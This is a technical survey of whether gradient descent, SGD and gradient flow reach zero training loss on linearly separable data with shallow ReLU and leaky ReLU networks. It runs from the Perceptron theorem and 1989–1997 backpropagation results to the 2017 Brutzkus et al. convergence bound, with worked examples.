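# Do gradient methods reach zero training loss on linearly separable data? Results on shallow ReLU networks

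## The data, the network and the question

Since 1989, researchers have asked whether gradient-based training, the standard way of fitting a neural network to data, can fail even when the data are linearly separable, which makes classification easy. Each example is a point x, a list of d numbers, with a label y that is either +1 or −1, and the task is to find a function that is positive on the +1 points and negative on the −1 points. The data are linearly separable when some flat boundary (a line in the plane, a hyperplane in higher dimensions) has all the +1 points on one side and all the −1 points on the other. The Perceptron algorithm, which adjusts only the boundary, always finds such a boundary when one exists.

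A neural network can also represent a flat boundary, so some choice of weights classifies these data perfectly. Training may not find such weights, and can stop at ones that get some points wrong. *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data* (Wang, Giannakis and Chen, 2019) argues that the case is still useful to study because a perfect fit is known to be possible, so a researcher can tell whether training succeeded. On other data, researchers usually don't know the lowest loss the network could reach.

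### Separable data and the margin

In symbols, the points (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are linearly separable if there is a vector w* with

yᵢ(w*·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where w*·x is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The 1 on the right is only a convention. If a vector w gets every sign right, dividing it by the smallest of the n products yᵢ(w·xᵢ) produces a w* that meets the condition. The boundary w*·x = 0 passes through the origin, which is less of a restriction than it sounds: appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every x turns the last entry of w* into an offset.

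The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest data point. Many vectors satisfy the condition, and the shortest, w*, gives the widest margin, 1/‖w*‖, where ‖w*‖ is its length. For example, if the data are the points (2, 0) with label +1 and (−2, 1) with label −1, the shortest valid vector is w* = (½, 0). The boundary is then the vertical axis, and both points lie at distance 1/‖w*‖ = 2 from it. When the gap between the classes is narrow, w* is long, which is why ‖w*‖ appears in bounds on training time.

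### The network

A two-layer (or shallow) network has one hidden layer of k neurons and computes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x) + … + v_kσ(w_k·x).

Neuron j takes the inner product of x with its input weights w_j, applies a fixed function σ, and adds the result times its output weight v_j to the network's output f(x). The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. The function σ is either the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(z) = max(0, z), or the leaky ReLU, σ(z) = max(αz, z), with a constant α between 0 and 1. The two are equal for positive z. For negative z the ReLU is zero and flat, while the leaky ReLU has slope α, and much of what follows depends on this difference. A neuron is active on a data point x when w_j·x is positive.

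Different weights can give the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes both ways this happens. One can reorder the neurons, or one can multiply w_j by a positive number c and divide v_j by c, because both versions of σ satisfy σ(cz) = cσ(z) for c > 0. Rescaling can therefore move the size of an output weight into the input weights, so only its sign affects what the network can represent. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, use this to simplify the problem by fixing half of the output weights at +v and half at −v and training only the w_j. Representing the same functions then takes at most twice as many neurons. Theorems about this version do not automatically apply when both layers are trained.

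With ReLU, one neuron is too few when both labels occur, because vσ(w·x) never changes sign. Two neurons are enough on every separable data set, thanks to the identity

σ(w*·x) − σ(−w*·x) = w*·x.

A ReLU network with input weights w* and −w* and output weights 1 and −1 computes σ(w*·x) − σ(−w*·x). This equals w*·x, because the second term is zero when w*·x is positive and the first is zero when it is negative. So y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every point. With the leaky ReLU, the same weights give (1 + α)(w*·x), so the inequality still holds. A wider network can do the same by setting the weights of its spare neurons to zero.

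### Zero error and zero loss

The training error is the fraction of training points that the network gets wrong. A small change in the weights usually leaves this fraction unchanged, so it cannot guide small adjustments. Gradient methods therefore minimise a training loss, which is a penalty averaged over the training data. The penalty depends on the product y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. Three penalties are common in this literature: the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yf), the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−yf)) and the exponential loss exp(−yf).

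| y·f(x) | Prediction | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | wrong | 2 | 1.313 | 2.718 |
| 0.1 | right | 0.9 | 0.644 | 0.905 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 0.313 | 0.368 |
| 10 | right | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

A network with y·f(x) = 0.1 on every point has zero training error and a hinge loss of 0.9. Large networks can also have zero training error and positive loss. In an experiment in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020), VGG-16, a deep image classifier, reached 100% accuracy on its training images while its loss was still about 0.001.

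Conversely, an average hinge loss below 1/n guarantees that all n points are classified correctly, because a point on the wrong side of the boundary, or exactly on it, has a hinge loss of at least 1. A network with zero error can also be rescaled to have zero hinge loss. If the smallest value of y·f(x) is some m between 0 and 1, multiplying every output weight by 1/m raises all the values to at least 1.

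Only the hinge loss can equal zero at finite weights. It does so when y·f(x) ≥ 1 on all the data, which the two-neuron network above achieves. The logistic and exponential losses are positive for every finite output and approach zero only as the outputs grow without bound. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for a linear classifier, the loss falls roughly like 1/t after t steps, while the weight vector grows only like the logarithm of t. "Reaching zero loss" therefore means that the hinge loss equals zero exactly, and that the other two converge to zero.

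This report uses zero training loss to test whether the optimisation worked. Practitioners, however, do not always want zero loss. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) found in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* that deliberately keeping the loss at a small positive level improved predictions on new data.

### Gradient descent, SGD and gradient flow

Gradient descent starts from some weights θ (all the w_j, and the v_j too if both layers train) and repeats the step

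θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss L, the vector of its slopes, and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only a few data points per step, often a single one picked at random. For a ReLU network with the hinge loss, SGD on one point (x, y) has a simple form. If y·f(x) is already 1 or more, nothing changes. Otherwise each neuron that is active on x moves by

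w_j ← w_j + η v_j y x,

and each neuron whose input w_j·x is negative stays where it is. With a leaky ReLU those neurons move as well, by α times the amount.

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights θ then follow a continuous curve with velocity −∇L(θ), which is easier to analyse. ReLU and the hinge loss each have a kink where the slope jumps and no gradient exists. Analyses such as *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) replace the gradient there with the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all weighted averages of the gradients found arbitrarily close by. For |z| at z = 0, the nearby slopes are −1 and +1, so the Clarke subdifferential is the interval from −1 to 1.

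Soudry and colleagues study linear classifiers trained with losses of the logistic kind. They take the inner product of the gradient with w*. Every data point contributes a negative number, so the sum is negative and the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step therefore cannot converge to finite weights, and the loss goes to zero from any starting point. The rest of this report examines how a hidden layer affects this guarantee.

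### Two ways to see that the loss is not convex

A function is convex if, between any two points, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those points. Wherever the slope of a convex function is zero, the function is at its minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a higher point. The hinge loss of a linear classifier is convex in w, but the hinge loss of a network is not, as an example with one data point and one neuron shows.

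Let x = 1 and y = +1, and let the network be f = max(0, w), with the output weight fixed at 1. The loss is 0 at w = 1 and 1 at w = −1. Halfway between them, at w = 0, the output is 0 and the loss is 1, which is above the average of the two losses, ½. The loss is 1 for all w ≤ 0, falls with slope −1 between 0 and 1, and is 0 for all w ≥ 1.

On this graph, training from w = 0.2 with step size 0.1 adds 0.1 to w at each step, so after eight steps w is 1 and the loss is zero. From w = −0.2 the slope is zero, so w never changes and the loss stays at 1. The only data point is then a dead data point, because the neuron is inactive on it. If the starting value comes from a distribution symmetric around zero, training fails half the time.

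*The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2018) defines a critical point as a weight setting where the Clarke subdifferential of the loss contains zero. Where the loss is smooth, this means the gradient is zero. A local minimum is a setting with no lower loss nearby, and a global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere. Every local minimum is a critical point, but the converse is false. In this example, w = 0 is critical because the nearby slopes are 0 and −1, but it is not a local minimum because a small move to the right lowers the loss. A spurious local minimum is a local minimum whose loss is higher than the global minimum. Every w < 0 is a spurious local minimum, because the loss is 1 there and at all nearby points, but 0 at w = 1. A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.

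The loss is also non-convex when both layers are trained, even without inactive neurons. For any separable data set, the two-neuron solution has neuron 1 at (w*, 1) and neuron 2 at (−w*, −1), where each pair lists input weights and output weight. Swapping the neurons leaves the function unchanged, so the loss is again 0. Averaging the two settings makes every weight 0, so the output is 0 on all points and the hinge loss is 1. On the straight line from one solution to the other, the network computes s²(w*·x), with s running from 1 to −1, so a point exactly on the margin has a loss of 1 − s².

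The point where all weights are zero is a saddle point. The gradient is zero there because the derivative with respect to each w_j is proportional to v_j, the derivative with respect to each v_j is proportional to σ(w_j·x), and both v_j and σ(w_j·x) are zero. Moving the weights (w_j, v_j) of two neurons to (εw*, ε) and (−εw*, −ε) for a small ε gives the output ε²(w*·x) and lowers the loss, while flipping the signs of both output weights raises it.

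Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, call the largest rise of this kind the loss barrier between two networks. In the example the barrier is 1, and relabelling the neurons of one solution removes it because the two settings then coincide. For real networks from different training runs, a suitable reordering of the neurons often shrinks the barrier considerably. So some of the non-convexity of neural networks comes from harmless duplicates of the same solution.

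### What non-convexity leaves open

The swap need not hinder training, but the flat stretch can stop it. The loss (vw − 1)², which Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) plot in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, is a simple example of the swap's geometry. It is 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 1 at their midpoint (0, 0), yet every local minimum is global. When only the hidden weights train, the leaky ReLU loss is also non-convex but has no bad critical points. The one-neuron ReLU loss is non-convex too, but gradient descent makes no progress if it starts on the flat stretch.

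General theory does not separate the two cases. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the standard argument for a smooth function that is bounded below. With a small enough step size, each step lowers the function by at least a fixed multiple of the squared length of the gradient. The total possible decrease is finite, so the gradients must shrink to zero. The function's value can still remain above its minimum, and the theorem does not cover ReLU losses because they have kinks.

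A condition that guarantees zero training loss has to rule out points where the gradient is zero but the loss is positive. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, use such a condition, called PL*, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least μ times the loss for some fixed μ > 0. If PL* holds in a large enough region around the starting weights, gradient descent on the square loss (half the sum of squared differences between output and target) drives the loss to zero. They prove that sufficiently wide networks satisfy PL* near their random starting weights, although the loss of such networks is non-convex even close to its global minima. The one-neuron example satisfies the condition between 0 and 1 but violates it for every w < 0, where the gradient is 0 and the loss is 1, so whether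 gradient descent reaches zero loss can depend on the starting weight.

The same happens with other losses. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, trained two ReLU neurons with the square loss to copy a linear function. They found valleys where the gradient is zero and the loss is positive. A run that started near zero reached the global minimum, but one that started further out stalled.

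Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) write in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* that a global theory of training finite networks from arbitrary starting weights "remains elusive". Much more can be proved when the data are linearly separable, because two neurons are always enough for zero hinge loss and w* gives a fixed direction against which to measure progress. The question is whether gradient descent, SGD or gradient flow, started from weights chosen without knowledge of w*, drives the training loss of a two-layer network to zero on such data, and how the answer depends on σ, the number of neurons, the loss and the starting weights.

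## Early results on backpropagation and separable patterns, 1989 to 1997

In 1989 researchers were comparing backpropagation, then a new way of training networks, with the Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in 1958. A theorem from the early 1960s guarantees that the Perceptron succeeds on separable data. With the loss function most researchers were using, backpropagation does worse on such data, though many had assumed it would do at least as well.

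### The Perceptron theorem

The Perceptron keeps one weight vector w, which starts at zero, and visits the data points in turn. If a point has y(w·x) ≤ 0, it lies on the wrong side of the boundary or on it, and the algorithm replaces w with w + yx. If no data point is longer than R, the algorithm makes at most R²‖w*‖² corrections, after which every point is on the right side.

The proof tracks w*·w and ‖w‖². Each correction raises w*·w by y(w*·x), which is at least 1, so after t corrections w*·w is at least t. Each correction also changes ‖w‖² by 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². Here 2y(w·x) is never positive, because the algorithm only corrects mistakes, so ‖w‖² is at most tR². An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, and therefore

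t ≤ w*·w ≤ ‖w*‖‖w‖ ≤ ‖w*‖R√t.

Dividing by √t and squaring gives t ≤ R²‖w*‖². For the points (2, 0) and (−2, 1) from the margin example, R² is 5 and ‖w*‖² is ¼. The bound is 1.25, so one correction is enough.

The algorithm never uses w*, which appears only in the proof. Later proofs about networks use a reference vector in the same way, and in 2017 Brutzkus and colleagues extended the whole argument, including its linear and square-root growth bounds, to a network with a hidden layer.

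### Why the squared error can fail

Backpropagation computes the gradient of a network's error layer by layer. In the 1980s its users usually gave the output neuron a sigmoid and minimised the squared error, (target − output)², summed over the data. A sigmoid is a smooth increasing function that levels off at both ends, such as tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. The target for a point labelled +1 might be 1, or a value inside that range such as 0.9.

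Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989), in *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, constructed separable data sets on which backpropagation always fails, even without a hidden layer, because the weights at the error's only minimum do not separate the classes. They also found four points in the plane for which training from a large region of starting weights ends at a local minimum, and showed that networks with hidden layers can fail on separable data too.

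The cause is that the squared error penalises an output for overshooting its target. Four points on a line are enough to see it. Let the points −1 and 0 have label −1, and let 1 and 10 have label +1, with the labels as targets. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the output be a straight line, ax + c, with no sigmoid. The function 2x − 1 separates the classes, but at x = 10 its output is 19, which costs 18² = 324. The line with the smallest squared error is much flatter:

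| x | Label and target | Output of the best line |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.55 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.39 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.23 |
| 10 | +1 | 1.17 |

The best fit misclassifies the point at x = 1 to keep the output at x = 10 close to its target. The same happens with a tanh output and targets of ±0.1, because tanh is almost linear near zero. The best fit then outputs about −0.02 at x = 1.

Targets nearer the ends of the output range make this kind of failure rarer. With targets of ±0.9, overshooting adds less than 0.1² = 0.01 per point to the squared error, while a misclassified point adds at least 0.9² = 0.81. Scaling up a separating weight vector therefore brings the total error below 0.01 times the number of points, so a global minimum can misclassify a point only if there are more than 81 points. Local minima can still exist with fewer points.

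Setting the target at or beyond the end of the range removes the penalty for overshooting, but gradient flow can then fail to separate the classes. In *Strategies for Teaching Layered Networks Classification Tasks*, Wittner and Denker (1988) built a two-point data set on which it never does so from certain starting weights. Their construction works with, for example, the point (2, 1) labelled +1 and the point (10, −1) labelled −1, a tanh output and targets of ±1. The weight vector (0, 1) separates these points. If training starts from w = (1, 1), however, w·x is 3 on the +1 point, which is right, and 9 on the −1 point, which is badly wrong.

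At an input of 9 the tanh is almost flat, so small changes to the weights barely affect the output. The correctly classified point, whose output is 0.995 and still short of 1, contributes about 90 times as much to the gradient as the misclassified −1 point. The weights drift up and to the right forever, and the −1 point never gets closer to being classified correctly. The error levels off near 4, although there is no local minimum and weights further along the direction (0, 1) bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

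### Removing the penalty for overshooting

Eduardo Sontag and Hector Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, proved that the squared error of a single tanh neuron can have a local minimum that is not global. "Folk knowledge" had held that this could not happen in their setting. Their example has 125 data points whose inputs and targets are all 1 or −1. Five input vectors appear 15 times each and their exact opposites once each, all with target 1. An eleventh vector appears 45 times. The error on the five pairs has its own minimum. Adding the eleventh vector moves the global minimum elsewhere, but the neuron's output on that vector is so flat near the old minimum that a local minimum remains there.

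These data are not separable, since no w can make both w·x and w·(−x) positive. The example disproves the folk belief about single neurons, but it is not another of the failures that Brady and colleagues found on separable data.

In *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do*, Sontag and Sussmann (1991) changed the loss so that it is zero whenever the output is at or beyond its target. For example, with outputs between 0 and 1 and cutoffs at 0.75 and 0.25, any output above 0.75 has zero loss when the desired output is 1 (Sontag, 1989, *BP, local minima, perceptrons*, a message to an internet newsgroup). With this loss and no hidden layer, every local minimum on separable data is global, and gradient flow reaches separating weights in finite time from any starting point.

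The argument of Soudry and colleagues, which takes the inner product of the gradient with w*, also explains the absence of bad minima here. Let s = y(w·x), and let h(s) be the loss on a point. The downhill direction −∇L has the inner product with w*

Σᵢ −h′(sᵢ) · yᵢ(w*·xᵢ).

Every factor yᵢ(w*·xᵢ) is at least 1. Under the new loss, −h′ is positive for points short of their targets and zero for the others, so the sum is zero only when every point has reached its target. Under the old loss, −h′ is negative for a point that overshoots, so its term can cancel those of misclassified points, as happens at the minimum in the table above.

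The new loss also works on the two-point example. With a cutoff at 0.9, the +1 point no longer contributes to the gradient at w = (1, 1), so the weights move in the direction (−10, 1), toward classifying the −1 point correctly. They move extremely slowly at first because the gradient from the −1 point is tiny.

Wittner and Denker had already proposed a condition that excludes such slow starts. They called a loss "well formed" if

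- h never rises as s grows,
- its downward slope is at least some fixed ε > 0 at every s ≤ 0, and
- h has a lower bound.

If the data are separable and the loss is well formed, gradient flow for a single neuron must reach separating weights. If it never did, some point would be misclassified at every moment, so by the same inner product argument the weights would always move faster than some fixed positive speed. The loss would then fall forever at no less than a fixed positive rate, which is impossible because the loss is bounded below.

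The logistic and exponential losses are well formed, and so is the hinge loss apart from its kink. The squared error on a sigmoid output is not. In these examples, which all used separable data and a single neuron, changing only the loss turned certain failure into guaranteed success. The choice of loss can also matter in larger networks. Wittner and Denker cite simulations by Levin, Solla and Fleisher in which replacing the squared error with a well-formed entropy loss sped up the training of a network with a hidden layer about tenfold.

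### How many minima one neuron can have

In 1996, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that the squared error of a single sigmoid neuron can have many local minima when no weights fit the data exactly. For a neuron with d inputs, some sets of n examples produce at least ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ distinct local minima, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. For example, 20 examples in ten dimensions can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 local minima.

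Auer and colleagues start their construction in one dimension. A single example with input x and a target inside the output range has zero error at exactly one weight, and its error is nearly constant far from that weight. If two examples have inputs of very different size, their zero-error weights are far apart. Each example's error is then nearly constant around the other's zero-error weight, so the total error has a local minimum near each one. For example, the inputs 10 and 0.7, with targets 0.55 and 0.25, give two minima. Adding examples on ever larger scales gives n minima for n examples. For d dimensions, they divide the examples among the coordinate axes. The total error is then a sum of d functions, each of a different weight, so any combination of their minima is a minimum of the sum.

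In the realizable case, where some weight vector w₀ fits every example exactly, every local minimum is global. Moving away from w₀ in a straight line changes each neuron input w·x steadily in one direction, and because the sigmoid is increasing, each output moves steadily away from its target. The error therefore never falls along this line.

Realizability is a stronger condition than separability. In the four-point example, one boundary separates the classes, but no line passes through all four targets. Under Sontag and Sussmann's loss, however, any separating weight vector has zero error once it is scaled by a large enough finite factor, so the straight-line argument applies again.

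Auer and colleagues also give a general way to avoid bad minima. Every increasing, differentiable output function has a "matching" loss that makes the error of a single neuron convex in its weights, whether or not the data are realizable. For the logistic sigmoid, this loss is the entropy loss, which for labels of ±1 is the logistic loss used throughout this report.

### Adding a hidden layer

Wittner and Denker thought a similar guarantee was probably impossible for networks with hidden units. A well-formed loss gives the output layer a sizeable gradient on a misclassified point, but the gradient can nearly vanish before it reaches the lower layers if the neurons in between are on the flat parts of their sigmoids.

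Gori and Tesi (1992), in *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation*, nevertheless proved that backpropagation converges under certain conditions on the architecture and the data, which linearly separable classes meet. They also constructed a simple example, necessarily with data that are not linearly separable, in which training gets stuck although a solution with zero error exists. In their experiments, multilayer networks classified new examples better than Perceptrons did, which suggests a reason to train a multilayer network even on separable data.

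Paolo Frasconi joined them for a further paper in 1997. As Laurent and von Brecht describe it, that paper treats one hidden layer of sigmoids, separable data and a smooth version of the hinge loss. In this setting a short calculation shows why bad local minima are absent. Let qᵢ ≥ 0 be the rate at which the loss on point i falls as yᵢf(xᵢ) grows, which is zero only when that loss is zero. For hidden neuron j, the inner product of w* with the downhill direction is

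(v_j/n) Σᵢ qᵢ g′(w_j·xᵢ) yᵢ(w*·xᵢ).

A sigmoid has positive slope everywhere, so no term in the sum is negative, and the term for any point with positive loss is positive. Therefore, if v_j is not zero, the gradient is nonzero whenever the loss is positive.

The remaining weight settings, where all the output weights are zero, can be critical points but not local minima. Giving a neuron a small output weight ε and shifting its input weights by Kε along w* changes the loss in two ways. The two changes together contribute a decrease proportional to Kε², and the change in output weight alone contributes an increase of order ε². For large K the decrease is bigger, so the loss has lower values arbitrarily close by.

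Deeper networks need extra assumptions. Brutzkus and colleagues report that Nguyen and Hein extended these results in 2017, assuming separable data and a condition on the rank of the weight matrices to show that every critical point is a global minimum. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, full rank only means that some output weight is not zero. Gori and Tsoi had already proved in *Comments on local minima free conditions in multilayer perceptrons* (1998) that the original conditions could be relaxed significantly.

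These results have two limitations that matter for later work. First, the absence of bad local minima does not guarantee that training converges, since the weights can drift off to infinity, as in the two-point example. Brutzkus and colleagues also object that these papers analyse the shape of the loss without direct implications for optimisation methods. Second, the calculation above requires g′ to be positive. With a ReLU, g′ is zero on every point where the neuron is inactive, so those points drop out of the sum.

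### Why NP-completeness does not apply

A famous negative result from the same period seems to contradict these results. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1992), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights lets a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron classify a given data set perfectly. Each neuron in their network outputs one of two values, depending on which side of a hyperplane its input lies. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. DasGupta (1995) traces this line of work to Judd, who was motivated by the fact that backpropagation is often very slow.

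For separable data, the answer to Blum and Rivest's question is always yes, because the network can reproduce a single flat boundary. The weights are also easy to find, since linear programming produces a separating hyperplane in polynomial time and the Perceptron produces one quickly if the margin is wide. The hard instances are data sets that no single hyperplane separates but that two hyperplanes together might. *Learning Efficiently with Neural Networks*, by Gori, Frasconi and Sperduti, accordingly lists linearly separable patterns as an "easy" class of learning problems.

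Gradient descent can fail on problems that other algorithms solve easily. The Perceptron easily separates the data sets of Brady and colleagues, but backpropagation with the squared error fails on them.

### The claim that wide networks have no bad minima

Gori and colleagues describe a second known way to avoid local minima: adding hidden neurons until the network can fit any training data, though this may worsen its predictions on new data. Xiao-Hu Yu claimed in 1992 that the squared error of such networks has no bad local minima, whether or not the data are separable. Yu and Guo-An Chen repeated the claim in 1995 for networks with one hidden layer.

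The idea is simple when there are as many hidden neurons as data points. Let rᵢ be the difference between output and target on point i. At a critical point the derivative with respect to every output weight v_j is zero, which means

Σᵢ rᵢ g(w_j·xᵢ) = 0 for every j.

These are n equations in the n unknowns rᵢ. If they are linearly independent, the only solution is rᵢ = 0 for all i, so the error is zero.

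The difficulty arises when the equations are dependent, for example because two neurons have the same input weights. A tiny change in the hidden weights makes the equations independent, and from there some path leads down to zero error. But the tiny change may slightly raise the error, and the error may then fall below its original value only after a large change in the output weights. The original point may therefore still be a local minimum.

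In *Comments on "Can backpropagation error surface not have local minima?"*, Hamey (1994) pointed out that the 1992 proof was flawed, and Yu replied that the problem was avoidable. In *A local minimum for the 2-3-1 XOR network*, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers (1999) then gave a counterexample to a version of the claim that requires only one fewer hidden neuron than data points. Their network has three hidden neurons and is trained on the four points of XOR, which no single line can separate. Its error surface has a region of local minima with non-zero error.

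*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Almost All Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) reports that the 1995 proof drew less scrutiny until Li and colleagues found a gap in it in 2018. The paper's own counterexamples are covered below with the results on the square loss. Li and colleagues proved the weaker result that sufficiently wide networks have no bad basins, which are valleys that training could leave only by first increasing the loss. Flat local minima with positive error remain possible, and gradient descent can stop there.

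## How SGD provably reaches zero loss with leaky ReLU networks

In 2017 Brutzkus and colleagues proved that SGD on a leaky ReLU network reaches a hinge loss of exactly zero on every linearly separable data set. The result holds for any number of neurons, any starting weights and any fixed step size. They also bounded the number of times SGD can change the weights, which the earlier work on sigmoid networks did not do.

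The network has 2k hidden neurons. Half of the output weights are fixed at v > 0 and half at −v, so SGD trains only the input weights. Every data point has norm at most 1, which rescaling can always ensure, so ‖w*‖ is at least 1. SGD uses one training point per step, and Brutzkus and colleagues call a step that changes the weights a non-zero update.

### Why every critical point is a global minimum

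An update on the point (x, y) adds ηv_j s_j yx to the input weights of neuron j. The slope s_j is 1 if the neuron is active on x and α if it is not. Take the inner product of this change with w* if v_j is positive and with −w* if v_j is negative. In both cases the result is

ηv s_j · y(w*·x) ≥ ηvα,

because y(w*·x) is at least 1 and s_j is at least α. So whichever point SGD draws, every neuron with positive output weight moves towards w* and every other neuron moves towards −w*. This is the separating-direction argument.

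The same calculation rules out bad critical points. Let W be the list of all 2k input weight vectors laid end to end, and let W* be the matching list with w* for the k positive neurons and −w* for the k negative ones. If q of the n training points have y·f(x) < 1, then

−∇L · W* ≥ 2kvα · q/n.

The right side is positive unless q is zero, so the gradient is nonzero while any point has positive loss. At a kink, the inequality holds for every gradient at nearby weights, and so for every average of them, which means the Clarke subdifferential does not contain zero. Every critical point therefore has zero loss. The printed proof omits the minus sign in the gradient of the hinge loss, but this does not affect the argument, which only needs all the terms to have the same sign.

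A similar calculation applied to the sigmoid networks of the 1990s, but a sigmoid's slope can be arbitrarily close to zero, so training could slow down without limit. The slope of a leaky ReLU is never below α. With v = 1/√(2k), dividing the inequality by the length of W*, which is √(2k)‖w*‖, gives

‖∇L‖ ≥ αq/(n‖w*‖).

While any point has positive loss, the gradient is therefore at least α/(n‖w*‖) long, and gradient flow reaches zero loss in finite time.

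The one-neuron example from the first section, f = max(0, w) with a single point at x = 1, got stuck at w = −0.2 because the loss is flat there. With a leaky ReLU and α = 0.1, the slope of the loss at −0.2 is −0.1. With a step size of 0.1, w reaches zero after 20 updates and reaches 1, where the loss is zero, after ten more.

The loss is still not convex. Take one point x = 1 with label −1, α = 0.5, and two neurons with input weights w and u and output weights 1 and −1. The loss is 1 at (w, u) = (1, 1) and 2.5 at (1, −1). At the midpoint (1, 0) it is 2, which is above the average of those two losses, 1.75.

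### Counting the updates

A gradient that never vanishes does not guarantee that SGD reaches zero loss, because a step that helps one point can undo progress on another, and the theorem allows steps of any size. Brutzkus and colleagues therefore adapt the Perceptron proof, using W* as the reference vector. The calculation is shortest when all the input weights start at zero.

**Progress along W\*.** Each of the 2k neurons contributes at least ηvα to W·W* at every non-zero update. After t updates,

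W·W* ≥ 2kηvα t.

**Growth of the weights.** An update changes ‖W‖² by

2η · y Σ_j v_j s_j (w_j·x) + η²v²‖x‖² Σ_j s_j².

Because s_j(w_j·x) equals σ(w_j·x), the first sum is the network's output f(x), so that part is 2η·y·f(x). It is less than 2η, since SGD updates only when y·f(x) < 1. The other part is at most 2kη²v², since no slope and no data point exceeds 1 in size. After t updates,

‖W‖² ≤ t(2η + 2kη²v²).

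**Combining the two.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also closes the Perceptron proof, gives

2kηvα t ≤ W·W* ≤ ‖W*‖‖W‖ ≤ √(2k)‖w*‖ · √(t(2η + 2kη²v²)).

The left side grows like t and the right side like √t, so t cannot grow forever. Squaring and dividing by t leaves

t ≤ (‖w*‖²/α²)(1 + 1/(kηv²)),

and with output weights ±1/√(2k) this becomes

t ≤ (‖w*‖²/α²)(1 + 2/η).

After at most this many non-zero updates, no point has positive loss and SGD stops changing the weights. For data with ‖w*‖ = 10 the bound takes these values:

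| α | η = 1 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 8,400 |
| 0.1 | 30,000 | 210,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,000,000 | 21,000,000 |

The Perceptron's bound for the same data is ‖w*‖² = 100. The term 2/η comes from the hinge loss, which still triggers updates on points that are already classified correctly but have y·f(x) below 1. With very large steps, a single update overshoots that threshold, and the term disappears. Brutzkus and colleagues note that large steps, which their worst-case analysis favors, often fail in practice.

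Nonzero starting weights increase the bound. If each neuron's input weights start with length at most 1/√(2k), the full formula gives about 1,460 updates instead of 1,200 for α = 0.5 and η = 1. Brutzkus and colleagues state the general result as ‖w*‖²/α² + O(‖w*‖²/min{η, √η}), where the O(·) hides a further factor of 1/α².

The bound also covers only the draws that change the weights. Near the end of training, a single point out of n may still have positive loss, and SGD then needs n draws on average to pick it. The expected number of draws is therefore at most n times the bound.

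### Why the width drops out

In a wider network, more neurons contribute to progress at each update, but the reference vector W* is also longer. With output weights of ±1/√(2k), these two effects on the bound cancel exactly. If v instead stays fixed as the width grows, the bound falls towards ‖w*‖²/α².

When the weights start at zero, there is a simpler reason the bound does not depend on k. All neurons with the same output weight receive the same first update and stay identical from then on, so the network behaves like one with two neurons, however wide it is. The theorem is more informative for unequal starting weights, because the neurons then differ and the bound still does not depend on k. Two neurons are enough for the guarantee, whereas proofs in the kernel regime need very wide networks, in which each neuron barely moves and the network behaves like a linear model.

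### What happens as α goes to zero

The guaranteed progress per update is 2kηvα, which shrinks to zero as α does. At α = 0 the neurons are ReLUs, and a dead data point produces no update. Brutzkus and colleagues showed in the same paper that the ReLU loss has spurious local minima, so their convergence theorem does not hold for ReLU networks.

The factor 1/α² may overstate the slowdown. To find a lower bound on the number of updates, Brutzkus and colleagues used d data points at the unit vectors e₁, …, e_d, all with label +1. Here w* is (1, …, 1) and ‖w*‖² = d. An update on one point doesn't affect the outputs on the others, so they could count the updates exactly. They started the positive neurons pointing away from the data and the negative neurons pointing towards it, and got a bound of order ‖w*‖/η + ‖w*‖².

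If the weights start at zero, an update on a point raises the output there by at most η, and the output has to reach 1. Each point therefore needs at least max(1, 1/η) updates, so the total is at least ‖w*‖² · max(1, 1/η). The upper bound is at most 3/α² times this lower bound, so its dependence on the margin and the step size is right, and only its dependence on α is in doubt.

The same points show how α matters. Let d = 100 and η = 1, so that ‖w*‖ = 10. From zero starting weights, SGD needs two updates per point, or 200 in total, for every α between 0 and 1. From the unfavourable start, with input weights of length 1/√(2k), the positive neurons first have to climb back to zero at the reduced slope α:

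| α | Updates from the unfavourable start |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 10,200 |
| 0 (ReLU) | never reaches zero loss |

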